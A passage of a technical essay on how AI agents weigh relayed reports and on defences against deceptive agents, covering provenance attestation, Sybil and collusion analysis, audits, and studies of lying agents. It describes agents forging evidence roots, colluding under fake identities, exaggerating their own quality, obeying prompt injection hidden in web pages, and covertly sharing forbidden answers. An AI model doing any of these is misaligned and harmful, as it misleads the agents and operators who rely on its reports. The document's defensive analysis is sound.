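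Counting the reports once gives 0.65 in every row. This is correct in the bottom row, where the correspondents add nothing to what the informant said. In the top row, the informant never errs and the three correspondents make mistakes independently. The second and third reports are therefore as informative as the first, even though all three share a source, and the instruction to count once discards them.

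Shao and colleagues gave models three reports from each of two sources, with or without an instruction to use only the earliest report from each. In the 744 cases where a source's reports erred independently, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always followed the instruction, which made their estimates less accurate. Without it, they were within 0.001 of the correct probability in 743 and 744 cases respectively. With it, their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.21.

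Two smaller models responded differently. Claude Haiku 5.5 normally gives too much weight to agreeing reports from one source. The instruction increased its squared error by 0.030 when the reports' errors were independent and reduced it by 0.030 when the reports always agreed. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 of the 744 cases with independent errors, yet its squared error fell by 0.014. It often just repeats the starting probability, and the instruction made it do so a little less. Whether a model's answers improve therefore has to be measured separately from whether it complies.

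The prompts in this study gave the exact error rates of informants and correspondents, which D would rarely know. In a follow-up, the researchers described the dependence only in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the fully informed answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 when they had the figures.

For agent messages, the instruction should tell D to use the steps in the message record to distinguish copies from second readings, and to give second readings some extra weight but copies none.

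### An instruction, a table or a separate program

An instruction is the easiest option to add because it needs no new software. It worked for GPT-5.5 on the clinical trials, but it did nothing for some small models, and a badly chosen rule hurt the performance of the strongest ones. Shao and colleagues also tested a gentler note. They told the model that a copy adds nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note's largest average loss for any of the four models at any level of correlation was 0.0002, but its benefit was also small. When the reports always agreed, it improved Haiku's squared error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for counting once. The note is therefore a safe default for a strong receiver, though it does little to correct one that overcounts.

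A structured table puts the provenance in front of the model when it decides. Zhang and colleagues tested this on three Qwen models by adding the same facts in different forms. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts in prose raised the swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging them in a table did not change the effect further, but adding a rule about how to weigh the evidence raised it to 64.4. A second model of the same size followed a similar pattern, while the smallest model's swap effect stayed below 1 point throughout. The table did make the two larger models about 10 points more responsive to separate roots than the prose did.

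The format can also change how heavily a model weighs the same evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (*Same Answer, Different Future*, 2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a list or as totals of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. The original 64 tosses had as much influence as 20 to 53 new tosses when listed, and as much as 9 to 151 when given as totals. When a reasoning step wrote out the totals first, the range was 58 to 67 in either format. The answers followed the written totals even when those were wrong, so software should count the roots before it fills in a table for D.

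A separate program can combine the sources instead of the model. In Wu's design, a model reads each source in its own request and returns a conclusion, a reliability category, a reason and the source. The program then combines the results with fixed arithmetic. The category is based on things software can observe, such as the length of the source and whether the model gave a reason grounded in the text, rather than on the model's stated confidence. The same inputs always give the same answer, and an operator can correct a faulty weight without having the model reread the sources. The program can also return no conclusion, whereas a model asked for a conclusion will usually supply one.

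Separate readers would miss a mismatch like the one between the ordered and delivered connectors, because no single reader sees all the evidence. Operators also have to estimate error rates and maintain the program. Wu recommends giving everything to one model when the sources are few, similar and undisputed. The case for the program's arithmetic is still mostly theoretical, because the system Wu measured used a weighted vote with weights set by hand.

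Any program that groups reports will pass on its grouping errors. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) measured the effect on four small models by changing only how software divided the same text into records. Splitting one source's text into four records increased its influence on the answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging text from four sources into one record reduced its influence by 9 to 32 points. A program with a wrong list of roots could therefore bring back the double counting it was meant to prevent, or hide real confirmation.

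Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol calculated almost perfectly when they had the error rates, so better arithmetic isn't a strong reason to use a program with the best models. A program needs those rates too. It is most useful when the receiver is a small model, the number of sources varies widely, or someone must be able to check how the system reached its figure.

In the factory case, combining the three makes sense. Software would group the messages by root, calculate 0.70 and give D a single record with that figure and a short note that the three messages are copies. D would still read the article and decide whether anything in it affects the figure, such as a sentence saying the stoppage is a planned holiday.

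### Measuring the gain before adopting a change

Shao and colleagues propose a test they call the paired gain. An operator collects claims whose truth is now known and asks the model for a probability on each one twice, with and without the change. If p₀ is the probability without the change, p₁ is the probability with it, and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, then

paired gain = average of [(p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²]

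This is the old Brier score minus the new one, so a positive figure means the change helped. The same comparison works for an instruction, a table or a separate program.

Suppose D answers 0.93 without an instruction and 0.70 with it, and 70% of such claims are true. The instruction worsens the score by 0.0851 on a true claim and improves it by 0.3749 on a false one. The average gain is 0.3 × 0.3749 − 0.7 × 0.0851, or about 0.053, which is the square of 0.23, the distance between 0.93 and the correct answer. The operator can measure this gain without knowing that the correct answer was 0.70, because the uncertainty that no receiver could remove affects both scores equally and cancels out.

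Individual outcomes are noisy, so detecting a small gain takes many claims. If every test claim were like this one, the gain would reach twice its standard error with about 64 claims. If D had been only 0.05 too high, reaching that level would take more than 1,300.

An operator who lacks that many resolved claims can use artificial cases like those in the study, where the correct probability is known and can replace the outcome. This removes the noise from outcomes, but how informative the results are depends on how realistic the cases are.

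The test set should separate copies, second readings and independent reports. Haiku's result changed sign between weakly and strongly correlated reports, so an average over a mixture could hide a large loss on one kind. Shao and colleagues recommend adopting a change only if the whole confidence interval for the gain is above a margin that covers the cost of the extra tokens. By that standard, the counting instruction would fail for GPT-6 Luna at three of the four correlation levels, where the interval included zero.

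A result applies only to the model and prompt that the operator tested. In one follow-up, changing the sentence about how to format the answer in a later run cut the number of Haiku's answers within 0.001 of the correct probability from 375 to 75 out of 998. Operators should therefore repeat the test whenever they change the model or prompt, and at regular intervals if the provider can update the model without notice. Testing the counting instruction on the study's main cases takes 5,952 requests per model. The full study used 14,400 requests per model, which cost $0.43 for GPT-6 Luna and $80.06 for Claude Opus 5.5.

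## Stopping a dishonest agent from forging provenance

If the website that agent C found had sent its own reporter to the factory, agent D could raise its confidence in the stoppage from 0.70 to about 0.845. So far, D has no way to check whether the website did. If C invents a reporter's visit and adds it to its message record as a new evidence root, D's confidence passes 0.80 and D spends $80,000 on a new supplier.

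D receives the same record in each of three cases. C's operator might want D to switch. C might be mistaken about its own actions, since language models sometimes report tool results that they never received. Or C might have obeyed hidden text on the web page telling any AI agent to report a visit by a reporter, an attack known as prompt injection.

Agents have a reason to exaggerate when their statements about themselves bring them work. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a system that gave each task to whichever of ten agents claimed the highest quality. Three agents exaggerated, and they got every task. The average quality of the work was 0.55, compared with 0.68 when the system chose agents at random and 0.95 when it knew their true quality. The simulation's design nearly guaranteed this result, because the three exaggerated enough to claim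 higher quality than all the others. When Prakash varied the number of dishonest agents and the size of their exaggerations, choosing by claimed quality was worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 set-ups.

### What a signature proves

The sender computes a digital signature from the exact text of a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If C signs its message, D knows that somebody with C's key signed it and that nobody has changed the text since. Other agents then can't write in C's name. But C can still invent a reporter's visit and sign the message that describes it.

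To catch the invention, D needs an attestation, a record of an event made and signed by a party other than the agent that reports the event. Designs differ in who that party is.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software that runs the agent also runs each tool the model asks for, then signs a receipt that records the tool's name, the time, and digests of the input and output. The model has no access to the signing key, so it can't produce a receipt for a search that never happened. However, checking a receipt takes the same secret key as signing one. If D belonged to another company, it would need a key that let it forge C's receipts in order to check them.

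In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that the agent called signs the receipt. D would not have to trust any software on C's side, but the news website would have to sign receipts.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a third arrangement, Proof-Carrying Messages. A separate service records what the agent does, and anyone with that service's public key can check the records.

### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

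1. Before C uses a tool, it asks the recording service, which allows the call, refuses it or asks a person. The service records the decision.
2. A separate program, the executor, runs the call and reports the result directly to the service. C can also run a call itself and report the result, but the service marks that record as C's own report.
3. The service adds every record to a log that C can't write to.
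4. C drafts a message, lists its claims and chooses which records to attach to each one. The service checks that C is writing under its own name, adds the time and a one-time number, and signs the whole message. C never holds a key.
5. D's software checks the message and the records using a public key that it already trusts. This takes about a millisecond, and D doesn't need to contact C or the service.

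D's software then gives each claim one of three results. A claim is "proven" if a record made by someone other than C establishes it. It is "unproven" if C attached no evidence, if the only evidence is C's own report, or if the software can't tell whether a record matches. It is "failed" if the evidence is invalid or doesn't support the claim, or if the claim breaks the rules. D rejects any message with a failed claim, and treats an unproven claim as C's word.

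Keeping "unproven" apart from "failed" protects honest agents that have no evidence to attach. Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, and the software marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

The protocol currently covers four kinds of claim: that a test command succeeded, that a named person approved something, that the agent connected to a website, and that the agent wrote a particular file. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, about ten times its size without the evidence. The receiving model never has to read the evidence, though.

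### Merkle logs and inclusion proofs

D must be able to check that a record is in the log without downloading the whole log. The standard solution is a Merkle tree, which engineers also use for public logs of website security certificates.

Suppose the log has eight records. The service computes a digest (a short code) from each one. It then joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair, which gives four. Repeating this gives two, then a single top digest. Changing any record changes every digest above it, including the top one. The service signs the top digest together with the number of records.

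To show D that record 3 is in the log, C sends the record and three digests: the one for record 4, the joint one for records 1 and 2, and the joint one for records 5 to 8. D computes the digest of record 3, joins it with the digest of record 4, and then joins the result with the other two digests in turn. If the final result matches the signed top digest, record 3 is in the log exactly as C sent it.

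The three digests are called an inclusion proof. They reveal nothing useful about the other seven records. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only 20 digests needed for a log of a million records.

The service could sign each record separately, but a log also makes it harder for the service to change past records. Outside parties called witnesses can countersign each new top digest, and they refuse if it is inconsistent with the ones they saw before. Proof-Carrying Messages can require witnesses but doesn't have to.

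### Why an agent's own report is never "proven"

Suppose C searches the web itself and tells the recording service that it found a reporter's account of the stoppage. The service adds this to the log, and C can attach the record with a valid inclusion proof. But the log records only that C *reported* finding the account, so D's software marks the claim "unproven".

Ghosh proves that C can't get a claim marked "proven" by filing reports, however many it files. The rule for each kind of claim returns "proven" only when it finds a record from the executor, a network monitor or a person's answer to an approval request. The service labels each record by who submitted it, not by its content, so C can't turn a report into an executor record by writing "from the executor" in it. The proof assumes that C can't impersonate the executor or tamper with the service.

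C can still mislead D by attaching somebody else's genuine record to the wrong claim. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a citation and an execution log can each be valid but belong to a different claim, a different run or an older version of the source.

Much of the Proof-Carrying Messages specification deals with such mismatches. For example, an agent chooses the names of its own tool calls, so it could name a harmless file read "refund-81-approved", have a person approve it, and then claim that the person approved refund 81. An early draft would have marked that claim as proven. The current rules require three linked records that show what the agent asked to do, what the service asked the person, and what the person answered.

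### Ghosh's benchmark

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from real runs of the recording service. The runs included real software tests, web requests to a local server, file writes and human approvals. Of the messages, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, edited records and widened permissions. The table shows how many lies each kind of receiver accepted.

| Receiver | What it checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
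|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 712 |
| A2A with signed agent cards | The signature on the sender's card | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature, the time and any reuse of the message | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed permission for a purchase | 509 |
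| AP2 | Signed permission for a purchase | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All three sets of checks | 365 |
| Proof-Carrying Messages | Whether somebody else's records establish each claim | 10 |

SCITT shows why a trusted log isn't enough. It can confirm that a record is in the log, but it has no rule connecting the record to the claim. It accepted 182 of the 192 lies about what had happened that didn't involve forged evidence.

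All ten lies that got past Proof-Carrying Messages used outdated evidence. In five, a set of tests had passed and then failed after the code changed, and the agent attached the record of the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had written a file twice and cited the first version.

The 1.4% acceptance rate is a poor estimate of how often an attacker would succeed. It is low because only ten of the 712 lies exploited this weakness. The protocol accepted all ten, and an attacker who knew about the weakness could exploit it in every lie.

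Another 76 lies were marked "unproven", and the remaining 626 were rejected. The low rate therefore also depends on receivers not acting on unproven claims. A receiver that ignored the label would have accepted 86 lies, or 12%.

The comparison with other protocols needs some care too. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lies and modelled the six deployed protocols from their specifications, without running their software. AP2 and Verifiable Intent missed all 450 lies about tests, websites and files, as expected of protocols built to authorise purchases. Some of the lies they caught were rejected only because the messages lacked details that the models required. Ghosh's best estimates for a faithful count are 553 for AP2 and 559 for Verifiable Intent.

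Ghosh also used the benchmark to revise the protocol. An earlier version accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh changed the rules to stop 13 of them, added 47 messages and ran the test again, so the final result doesn't measure how well the protocol catches unfamiliar lies. The protocol still missed two of the four targets Ghosh had set in advance. It accepted some lies, when the target was none, and it proved 76 of the 78 honest claims that had proper evidence, when the target was at least 99%. In the two failures, an agent had reached a website that returned "page not found", and the log counted this as a failed call.

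Two separately written checking programs agreed on all 926 messages, but both came from the same project. Nobody outside it appears to have published a test of the protocol, although anyone can use the code and benchmark.

### What a proven claim leaves open

**The recording service has to be trustworthy.** In the current version, a single key signs the messages, the permissions and the log, so anyone who steals it can forge all three. Witnesses would help only with the log. The service also has to be outside the agent's control, but that may not be enough for messages between companies. If the company that runs C also runs the service, D is protected from a hijacked C but not from a dishonest company.

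**A record can be out of date.** It establishes that something happened, but the situation may have changed since. Ghosh recommends that receivers set a maximum age for evidence and apply it to the oldest record, since a sender can always add newer ones. Ghosh has also designed, but not built, a format in which the sender must include every later record from the same run. This would have exposed the ten stale lies, but it would add about a kilobyte per later record. The format would not help D if the factory restarted on Thursday, because C's log contains only what C did. For that, D needs an age limit and a new check on the factory.

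**The sender can leave things out.** An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but it can't show that no other record contradicts it. Suppose C finds five independent reports, each right 70% of the time. Four say that the factory is running, and C sends D only the fifth, which says that it isn't, with flawless evidence. Starting from even odds, D would put the probability that the factory isn't running at 0.70. With all five reports, the odds would be (3/7)³ = 27/343, a probability of 0.07. The proposed format wouldn't reliably fix this, because C could read the unwelcome reports first and attach only the last one.

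**The source can be wrong.** Attestation removes doubt about the agent but not about the source. Suppose D thinks there is a probability q that agent A would report a stoppage whatever the journal wrote. The likelihood ratio of A's report is then

(0.7 × (1 − q) + q) / (0.3 × (1 − q) + q)

If q is 0.10, D's confidence is 0.66, and if q is 0.30, it is 0.61. A perfect record of what A read brings q down to 0 and D's confidence back up to 0.70. D's confidence can't go higher because the journal is still wrong 30% of the time.

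### What D could check in the factory case

| C's claim | What Proof-Carrying Messages can establish |
|---|---|
| "I connected to the news site" | Proven, if the executor or a network monitor recorded the connection |
| "The page reports a stoppage" | Nothing, because no claim type covers what a page contains |
| "The site sent its own reporter" | Nothing; a record of the page could show only that the site said so |
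| "The factory has stopped" | Nothing, because this isn't an action by C |

The second row is the most important gap for agents that pass on research. Other designs already contain what is needed to close it. The receipts in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* include a digest of the tool's output, in this case the page. The receipts that Hu and colleagues propose link a claim to the exact passage that supports it, with a quotation, its position and the version of the source. An executor that recorded both would let D confirm that the page reported a stoppage when C read it.

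Until then, D can limit the damage through how it combines reports. It should treat a root as separate only if an attestation supports it, and otherwise handle it like a root of unknown origin. D then relies on its best single report, so C's invented reporter leaves D at 0.70. D also has to take each source's reliability from its own records, or C could invent a source and claim it is right 99% of the time.

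Ghosh suggests running these checks before the model sees the message. Software would drop rejected messages and label each remaining claim as either proven or only asserted by the sender. A hijacked agent could still write a persuasive message, but it couldn't remove the label.

### Finding the author when the logs are gone

People often copy an agent's text into a report or an email without its message record. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing, a way to work out later which agent wrote which part.

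Each agent has its own secret key, which makes some tokens slightly more likely each time the model chooses one. The effect on any one token is too small to notice, but it adds up over a passage. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a 64-token window along the text, scores each stretch against every key, and looks for the points where the best-matching key changes.

In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. Two existing watermarking methods adapted to the task reached 74–84%, and GPT-5 mini, working from the text alone, reached 19–32%. The agents' scores on arithmetic and school maths problems did not change significantly.

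The recovered names were less useful for finding out which agent had caused a failure. One diagnostic method identified the responsible agent 54% of the time with the original names, 24% with the names that Nian and colleagues recovered, and 4% without names.

The signal survives light editing. Translating the text into French and back cost at most 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, and going through Chinese cost about 5. (The auditor knew where each agent's text began and ended in these tests, which made the task easier.)

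The method is meant for lost records, not forged ones. Nian and colleagues assume that every agent is honest and uses its key, and they don't test deliberate removal or forgery. The method also identifies who wrote the words, who may not be the source of the claim. Agent B's sentence about the factory would carry B's mark but no sign of the journal or A's note.

### Proving that two roots differ without naming them

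So far we have assumed that agents can name their sources, but intelligence agencies often can't. To catch a shared source like the Niger documents, France and the United States needed a way to compare their sources without revealing them.

*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) gives the open version of this test. Two claims count as independent if each has at least one recognised root and they share no roots. Without the first condition, an agent could look independent of everybody by listing no roots.

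Bara suggests a private version for cases such as a journalist who wants to show that two reports came from different people without identifying either. Each party would first make a cryptographic commitment to its list of roots, which hides the list but prevents its owner from changing it afterwards. They would then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince a reader that the lists don't overlap without revealing anything else about them. Bara leaves the construction to future work.

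*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) implements something similar for a simpler statement. One agent proves to another that a client's order is below a limit of $10 million without revealing that it is for $7.35 million. The proof is 608 bytes, takes about 7 milliseconds to make and check, and works over both MCP and A2A. Proving that two lists don't overlap is a different calculation, so these figures don't show how large that proof would be or how long it would take.

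A proof of this kind covers only what is in the envelope, so an agent could seal a made-up source and then truthfully prove that it differs from everyone else's. Gopalakrishna proposes tying each proof to an attestation, made by secure hardware, that a specific approved program read the value. So far, the attestation comes from a stand-in whose secret key anyone can work out, so it tests the procedure but provides no security.

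Another problem is that one source can have several names. If two agencies had given Curveball different code names, they could have produced a valid proof that their sources were different. The same would happen with digests of two scans of one forged document. The parties would first need a common way to identify a source, which is difficult when they are trying not to describe it.

Even a correct proof wouldn't establish independence, because different roots can still share an unrecorded source. The test could also leak information. If one agency commits to a list containing only one suspected informant and the other can't prove its list is different, the first learns who the informant is.

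### What exists and what is still a proposal

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Signed agent cards | Part of the A2A 1.0 standard |
| Recording service, log and three-way results | Working open-source code, with no published outside test |
| Sending Proof-Carrying Messages over A2A and MCP | Draft specification |
| Showing that nothing in the agent's run has undone the evidence | Design only |
| Linking a claim to the exact passage in a source | Separate research design, not part of Proof-Carrying Messages |
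| Identifying agents from their text | Research method, for honest agents only |
| Private proof that a value is below a limit | Working prototype, without the secure hardware |
| Private proof that two claims have different roots | Proposal |

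## Colluding agents that fake independence

Agent D gives more weight to a report with its own evidence root than to a copy, so other agents have a reason to hide their copying. D's confidence in the stoppage stays at 0.70 if an agent admits to copying, but rises to about 0.845 if the agent invents a root and D believes it, and D then changes supplier. A rival supplier that wants D's order would prefer the invented root, as would any relay paid by how much its reports change D's confidence.

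Removing the extra weight wouldn't help. If D counted every message equally, colluders could get the same result by sending plain copies, without lying about roots. Bara argues that a complete system would have to ensure that nobody gains by misreporting a claim's origin, and considers this an open problem.

### One party, many names

The term "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper on peer-to-peer networks. These networks often store a file on several machines in case one of them fails or is malicious. The extra copies give no protection if those machines are really one machine using different names.

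A network can check that two names belong to different parties by asking a trusted authority, by testing the names itself, or by letting names it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur shows that the second and third methods are weak. If the test is a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power, an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as 100 members, and if the tests happen at different times, it can pass as any number. If three accepted names are enough to admit a newcomer, an attacker who controls three can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

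Extra identities are especially easy to create with AI agents, because one operator can run thousands of copies of the same program. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is about 88 agents per person, though some of those people may run many agents openly.

### Five colluders against three honest agents

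Suppose the factory is running normally. Three honest agents check this separately and report that it hasn't stopped. Five colluders working for the rival supplier report that it has, each with an invented root. D starts from even odds and believes that each report is right 70% of the time, so each report of a stoppage multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each denial multiplies them by 3/7:

(7/3)⁵ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)² = 49/9

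This is a probability of about 0.845 for a false claim, which is enough to make D switch.

If D knows that one party controls all five colluders, it can count them as one report. The odds are then 7/3 × (3/7)³ = 9/49, a probability of about 0.155. This is still too high, because the colluders would report a stoppage whatever had happened. Their reports therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and D should use only the three denials, which give a probability of 0.073. A cap of one report per owner reduces the colluders' influence to that of one honest agent but doesn't remove it.

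The cap also depends on D knowing who owns each agent. The table shows D's probability of a stoppage, with the cap in force, when the colluders appear under several owners.

| Owners the five colluders appear under | Honest agents have three owners | Honest agents share one owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.845 | 0.97 |

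With five apparent owners, the cap has no effect on the colluders, and D is back at 0.845.

The last column shows how the cap hurts honest agents. Suppose they belong to one news agency that sent three correspondents to the factory on different days. Their reports are independent, but the cap counts them as one. Even with no colluders, D would be at 0.30 instead of 0.073. If the colluders claim five different owners, the cap is worse than no cap (0.97 against 0.845), because it restricts only the agents that were honest about their owner.

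D could lift the cap when an attestation shows that one owner's agents made separate observations. Or it could replace the strict cap with a partial discount, but that would also give some weight back to colluding agents that share an owner.

To make ownership harder to fake, Reid and colleagues suggest issuing at most one root credential per person, tying each agent to an accountable person or organisation, and looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent to a verified legal entity, so that each new identity has a real cost. Technical standards for such credentials exist, but Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted body issues the credentials to agents.

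Even perfect credentials wouldn't stop an attacker who hijacks other people's agents. Five hijacked agents with five genuine owners would pass every ownership check.

### Caps per base model

D could also cap the reports from agents that run on the same language model. Such agents tend to make the same errors, and they may not need a common owner to collude. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies of one model were forbidden to share quiz answers but still did so by guessing the same page titles on a shared wiki. They did this at an average rate of 17% in pairs and 56% in groups of 128.

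But D usually can't verify which model an outside agent runs on, so five colluders can claim to run on five different models. Honest agents are also likely to share a few popular models, and a strict cap would discard most of their separate evidence. A discount for shared models is more useful inside one company, where the operators know what each agent runs on.

### Anchored roots

Colluding agents will find it harder to pass off an invented root if D accepts only roots recorded somewhere they don't control, such as the journal's archive or a customs database. D can then check for the record and won't find one for a reporter's visit that never happened.

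*Binding Agent ID* describes a cryptographic proof that data came from a particular authenticated server and that nobody altered it on the way. Such a proof covers what a web page contained, which Proof-Carrying Messages currently don't. However, the rival supplier could set up five news sites, post the false story on each and obtain five valid proofs. D therefore has to decide which records count, and might, for example, require that a site was publishing long before the order was at stake.

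This requirement would also exclude some good evidence. A worker at the factory gate may know things that aren't in any database but have no outside record to show. D could still treat the worker's report as having an unknown root.

### Conservative combination

If D uses only its best single source, the number of colluders no longer matters. In the example, all eight sources have the same record, so D has to pick one before reading the reports. It ends at 0.70 if it picks a colluder and 0.30 if it picks an honest agent. Neither is above 0.80, so D keeps its supplier.

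This safety costs D money when the reports are honest. Two independent reports of a real stoppage justify a probability of 0.845. At that probability, staying has an expected cost of about $84,500, while switching costs $80,000. If D refuses to go above 0.70, it stays and loses about $4,500 on average. With three such reports, it loses about $12,700 on average.

Conservative combination protects against hidden overlap but not against false claims about quality. When the estimates are of a single number, covariance intersection gives all the weight to a colluder that claims to be extremely precise. D therefore has to work out each source's precision from D's own records, as it does for reliability.

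### When random audits deter forgery

An audit means that D, or somebody D trusts, picks a root and investigates whether it is real. In a simple model, a forger gains G if it succeeds. If the audit catches it, it loses L and gets none of the gain. With a probability p of being caught, the forger's average profit is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative when G < p × (G + L), so forging doesn't pay if

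p > G / (G + L)

Suppose the rival supplier would make $20,000 on D's order. The table shows how the required chance of being caught depends on what the supplier would lose.

| What the forger loses if caught | Required chance of being caught |
|---|---|
| $500, the value of a throwaway identity | 98% |
| $20,000 | 50% |
| $60,000, such as a deposit and future business | 25% |
| $180,000 | 10% |

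The first row shows why audits need some control over identities. If a forger can abandon its name and register another, D would have to catch almost every forgery.

The chance of being caught is the share of roots that D audits multiplied by the share of forgeries that an audit detects. If audits detect half of all forgeries, D must audit 50% of roots for a 25% chance of catching a forgery. If D audits after it has changed supplier and can't reverse the order, the forger keeps G even when caught. The condition then becomes p > G/L, which is 33% in the third row, and no audit rate is enough if L is smaller than G.

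A ring of colluders can be easier to stop than one forger. In the example, the five colluders with separate owners need all five reports to raise D's confidence above 0.80. If D audits before deciding and has a 10% chance of catching each invented root, its chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Discarding one report lowers D's confidence back to 0.70.

Heavy penalties also put honest agents at risk. If D audits a quarter of all roots and wrongly condemns 1% of the honest ones it audits, a $60,000 penalty costs an honest agent an average of $150 per root. The model assumes that forgers know roughly how often D audits and care only about average profit, but a government or a fanatic might accept a loss.

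### Paying agents for informative agreement

Audits require someone to find out the truth, which is sometimes impossible or too expensive. Peer prediction avoids this by paying an agent according to how its reports relate to those of other agents. If agents were paid simply for agreeing, they could all earn the maximum by always answering "stopped". In *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) instead pay each agent the mutual information between its reports and those of a randomly chosen peer, which measures how much one set of reports helps predict the other. An agent that always gives the same answer earns nothing, because its answers don't help predict anyone else's.

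Suppose agents report on many factories, half of which have stopped, and their errors are equally common in both directions. If two agents agree on a share a of the factories, the mutual information in bits is

1 + a × log₂ a + (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

Two honest agents with separate evidence, each right 70% of the time, agree on 58% of factories, so each earns about 0.019 bits per factory. If either agent garbles its answers, its reports become less useful for predicting the other's, so it earns less. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with many similar questions, telling the truth earns at least as much as any other strategy, whatever the other agents do.

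The proof assumes that each agent bases its report only on its own evidence, perhaps with some random changes. Copying breaks that assumption. An agent that copies its peer always agrees with it, so the formula gives 1 bit, more than 50 times the payment for honest reporting. The payment rule can't distinguish two agents that saw the same fact from two that shared an answer.

Colluders don't need evidence to exploit this. The five in the example could agree in advance on a random list of answers. A colluder then has a 4/7 chance of being paired with another colluder and earns about 0.57 bits on average. An honest agent has a 2/7 chance of being paired with another honest agent and earns about 0.005 bits.

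Even without copying, an agent that always reports the opposite of what it sees gets the same reward as an honest agent, because its answers are just as useful for prediction. Kong and Schoenebeck show that no truthful scheme of this kind can reward honest agents strictly more than agents that consistently swap the labels, unless the scheme starts with some knowledge of how the answers should be distributed.

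D could pay only for agreement between agents with different roots, but this would give colluders another reason to invent roots. When D can check even a few claims, a simpler scheme is better. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, study a rule that sometimes pays agents for matching a trusted evaluation and otherwise pays them a flat amount. This rule gives stronger guarantees of honest work than a large class of peer-prediction schemes and needs less access to the truth. D would probably do better to spend its money on phoning a few factories to check claims.

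### One liar among agents with separate facts

An agent doesn't always need false identities to deceive others. *When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents different parts of a story about an object that moves. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and back to the pantry. No agent sees every move, but together they have enough information to work out where the turnip is. Two of them, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move.

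Yan and colleagues ran 120 such stories twice with each of three models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. All the agents were honest in the first version, and in the second, one agent that had seen the last move lied about it. The share of runs in which most of the other four agents chose the correct location fell from 72.50% to 14.17%. In about half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the false location, and in the rest no location had a majority.

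The honest witness still told the truth, but the other agents endorsed its account in only 25.4% of their final statements, compared with 70.7% for the liar's. In some of the stories, they had reason to accept the liar's account. In the turnip story, the liar says somebody moved the turnip back to the bottle after Lucas saw it reach the pantry. Lucas's report doesn't contradict that, so an agent that trusts both witnesses should choose the bottle. The two leading models also ran at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek with none, so they might do better with more reasoning.

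The lie caused most of its harm even when the liar took no part in the discussion. In a test with GPT-5.5, the agent gave its evidence and then left before the discussion. The others found the right place in 93 of 120 stories (78%) when the agent had said nothing useful, but in only about 31% when it had lied, because honest agents kept repeating the lie.

A message record would help with this repetition by showing that all the retellings came from one original source. But the true account also had only one witness to the last move, so counting original sources would leave the agents unsure rather than lead them to the right answer. Yan and colleagues found a similar effect when they added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false location fell by 90%, but majorities for the right one fell too. To do better, the agents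 would need somebody else to record who was in the room and when. That record could also expose another lie in the study, in which an agent passed off an old report as a new one.

### True posts that suggest a false claim

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that agents can be misled without any false statements. For each of 1,090 rumours about six real news events, an AI system selected true details and arranged them in a feed of short posts from separate simulated publishers. The posts suggested the rumour but didn't state it. For example, one feed about the Sydney café siege mentioned hostages and a count of 13 people, and the agent reading it concluded that there were 13 hostages.

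Fourteen models, mostly small or older ones, read the feeds five times each and then judged whether the posts supported the rumour. Twelve of them accepted it more than 65% of the time. With a majority vote over the five readings, the models still accepted 59.6–75.0% of rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge model that saw the original posts as well as the five reports accepted 57.7–69.5%. The judge was a small open model, so a leading model might do better. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than known to be false, but the posts hadn't established those either.

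With a provenance record, all five readings would have listed the same posts, so D would not have taken their agreement for five confirmations. If the record had also tied the publishers to one owner, D would have known that a single party had chosen what it saw. But counting the five readings as one would not have fixed the main error, because a single reading usually accepted the rumour too.

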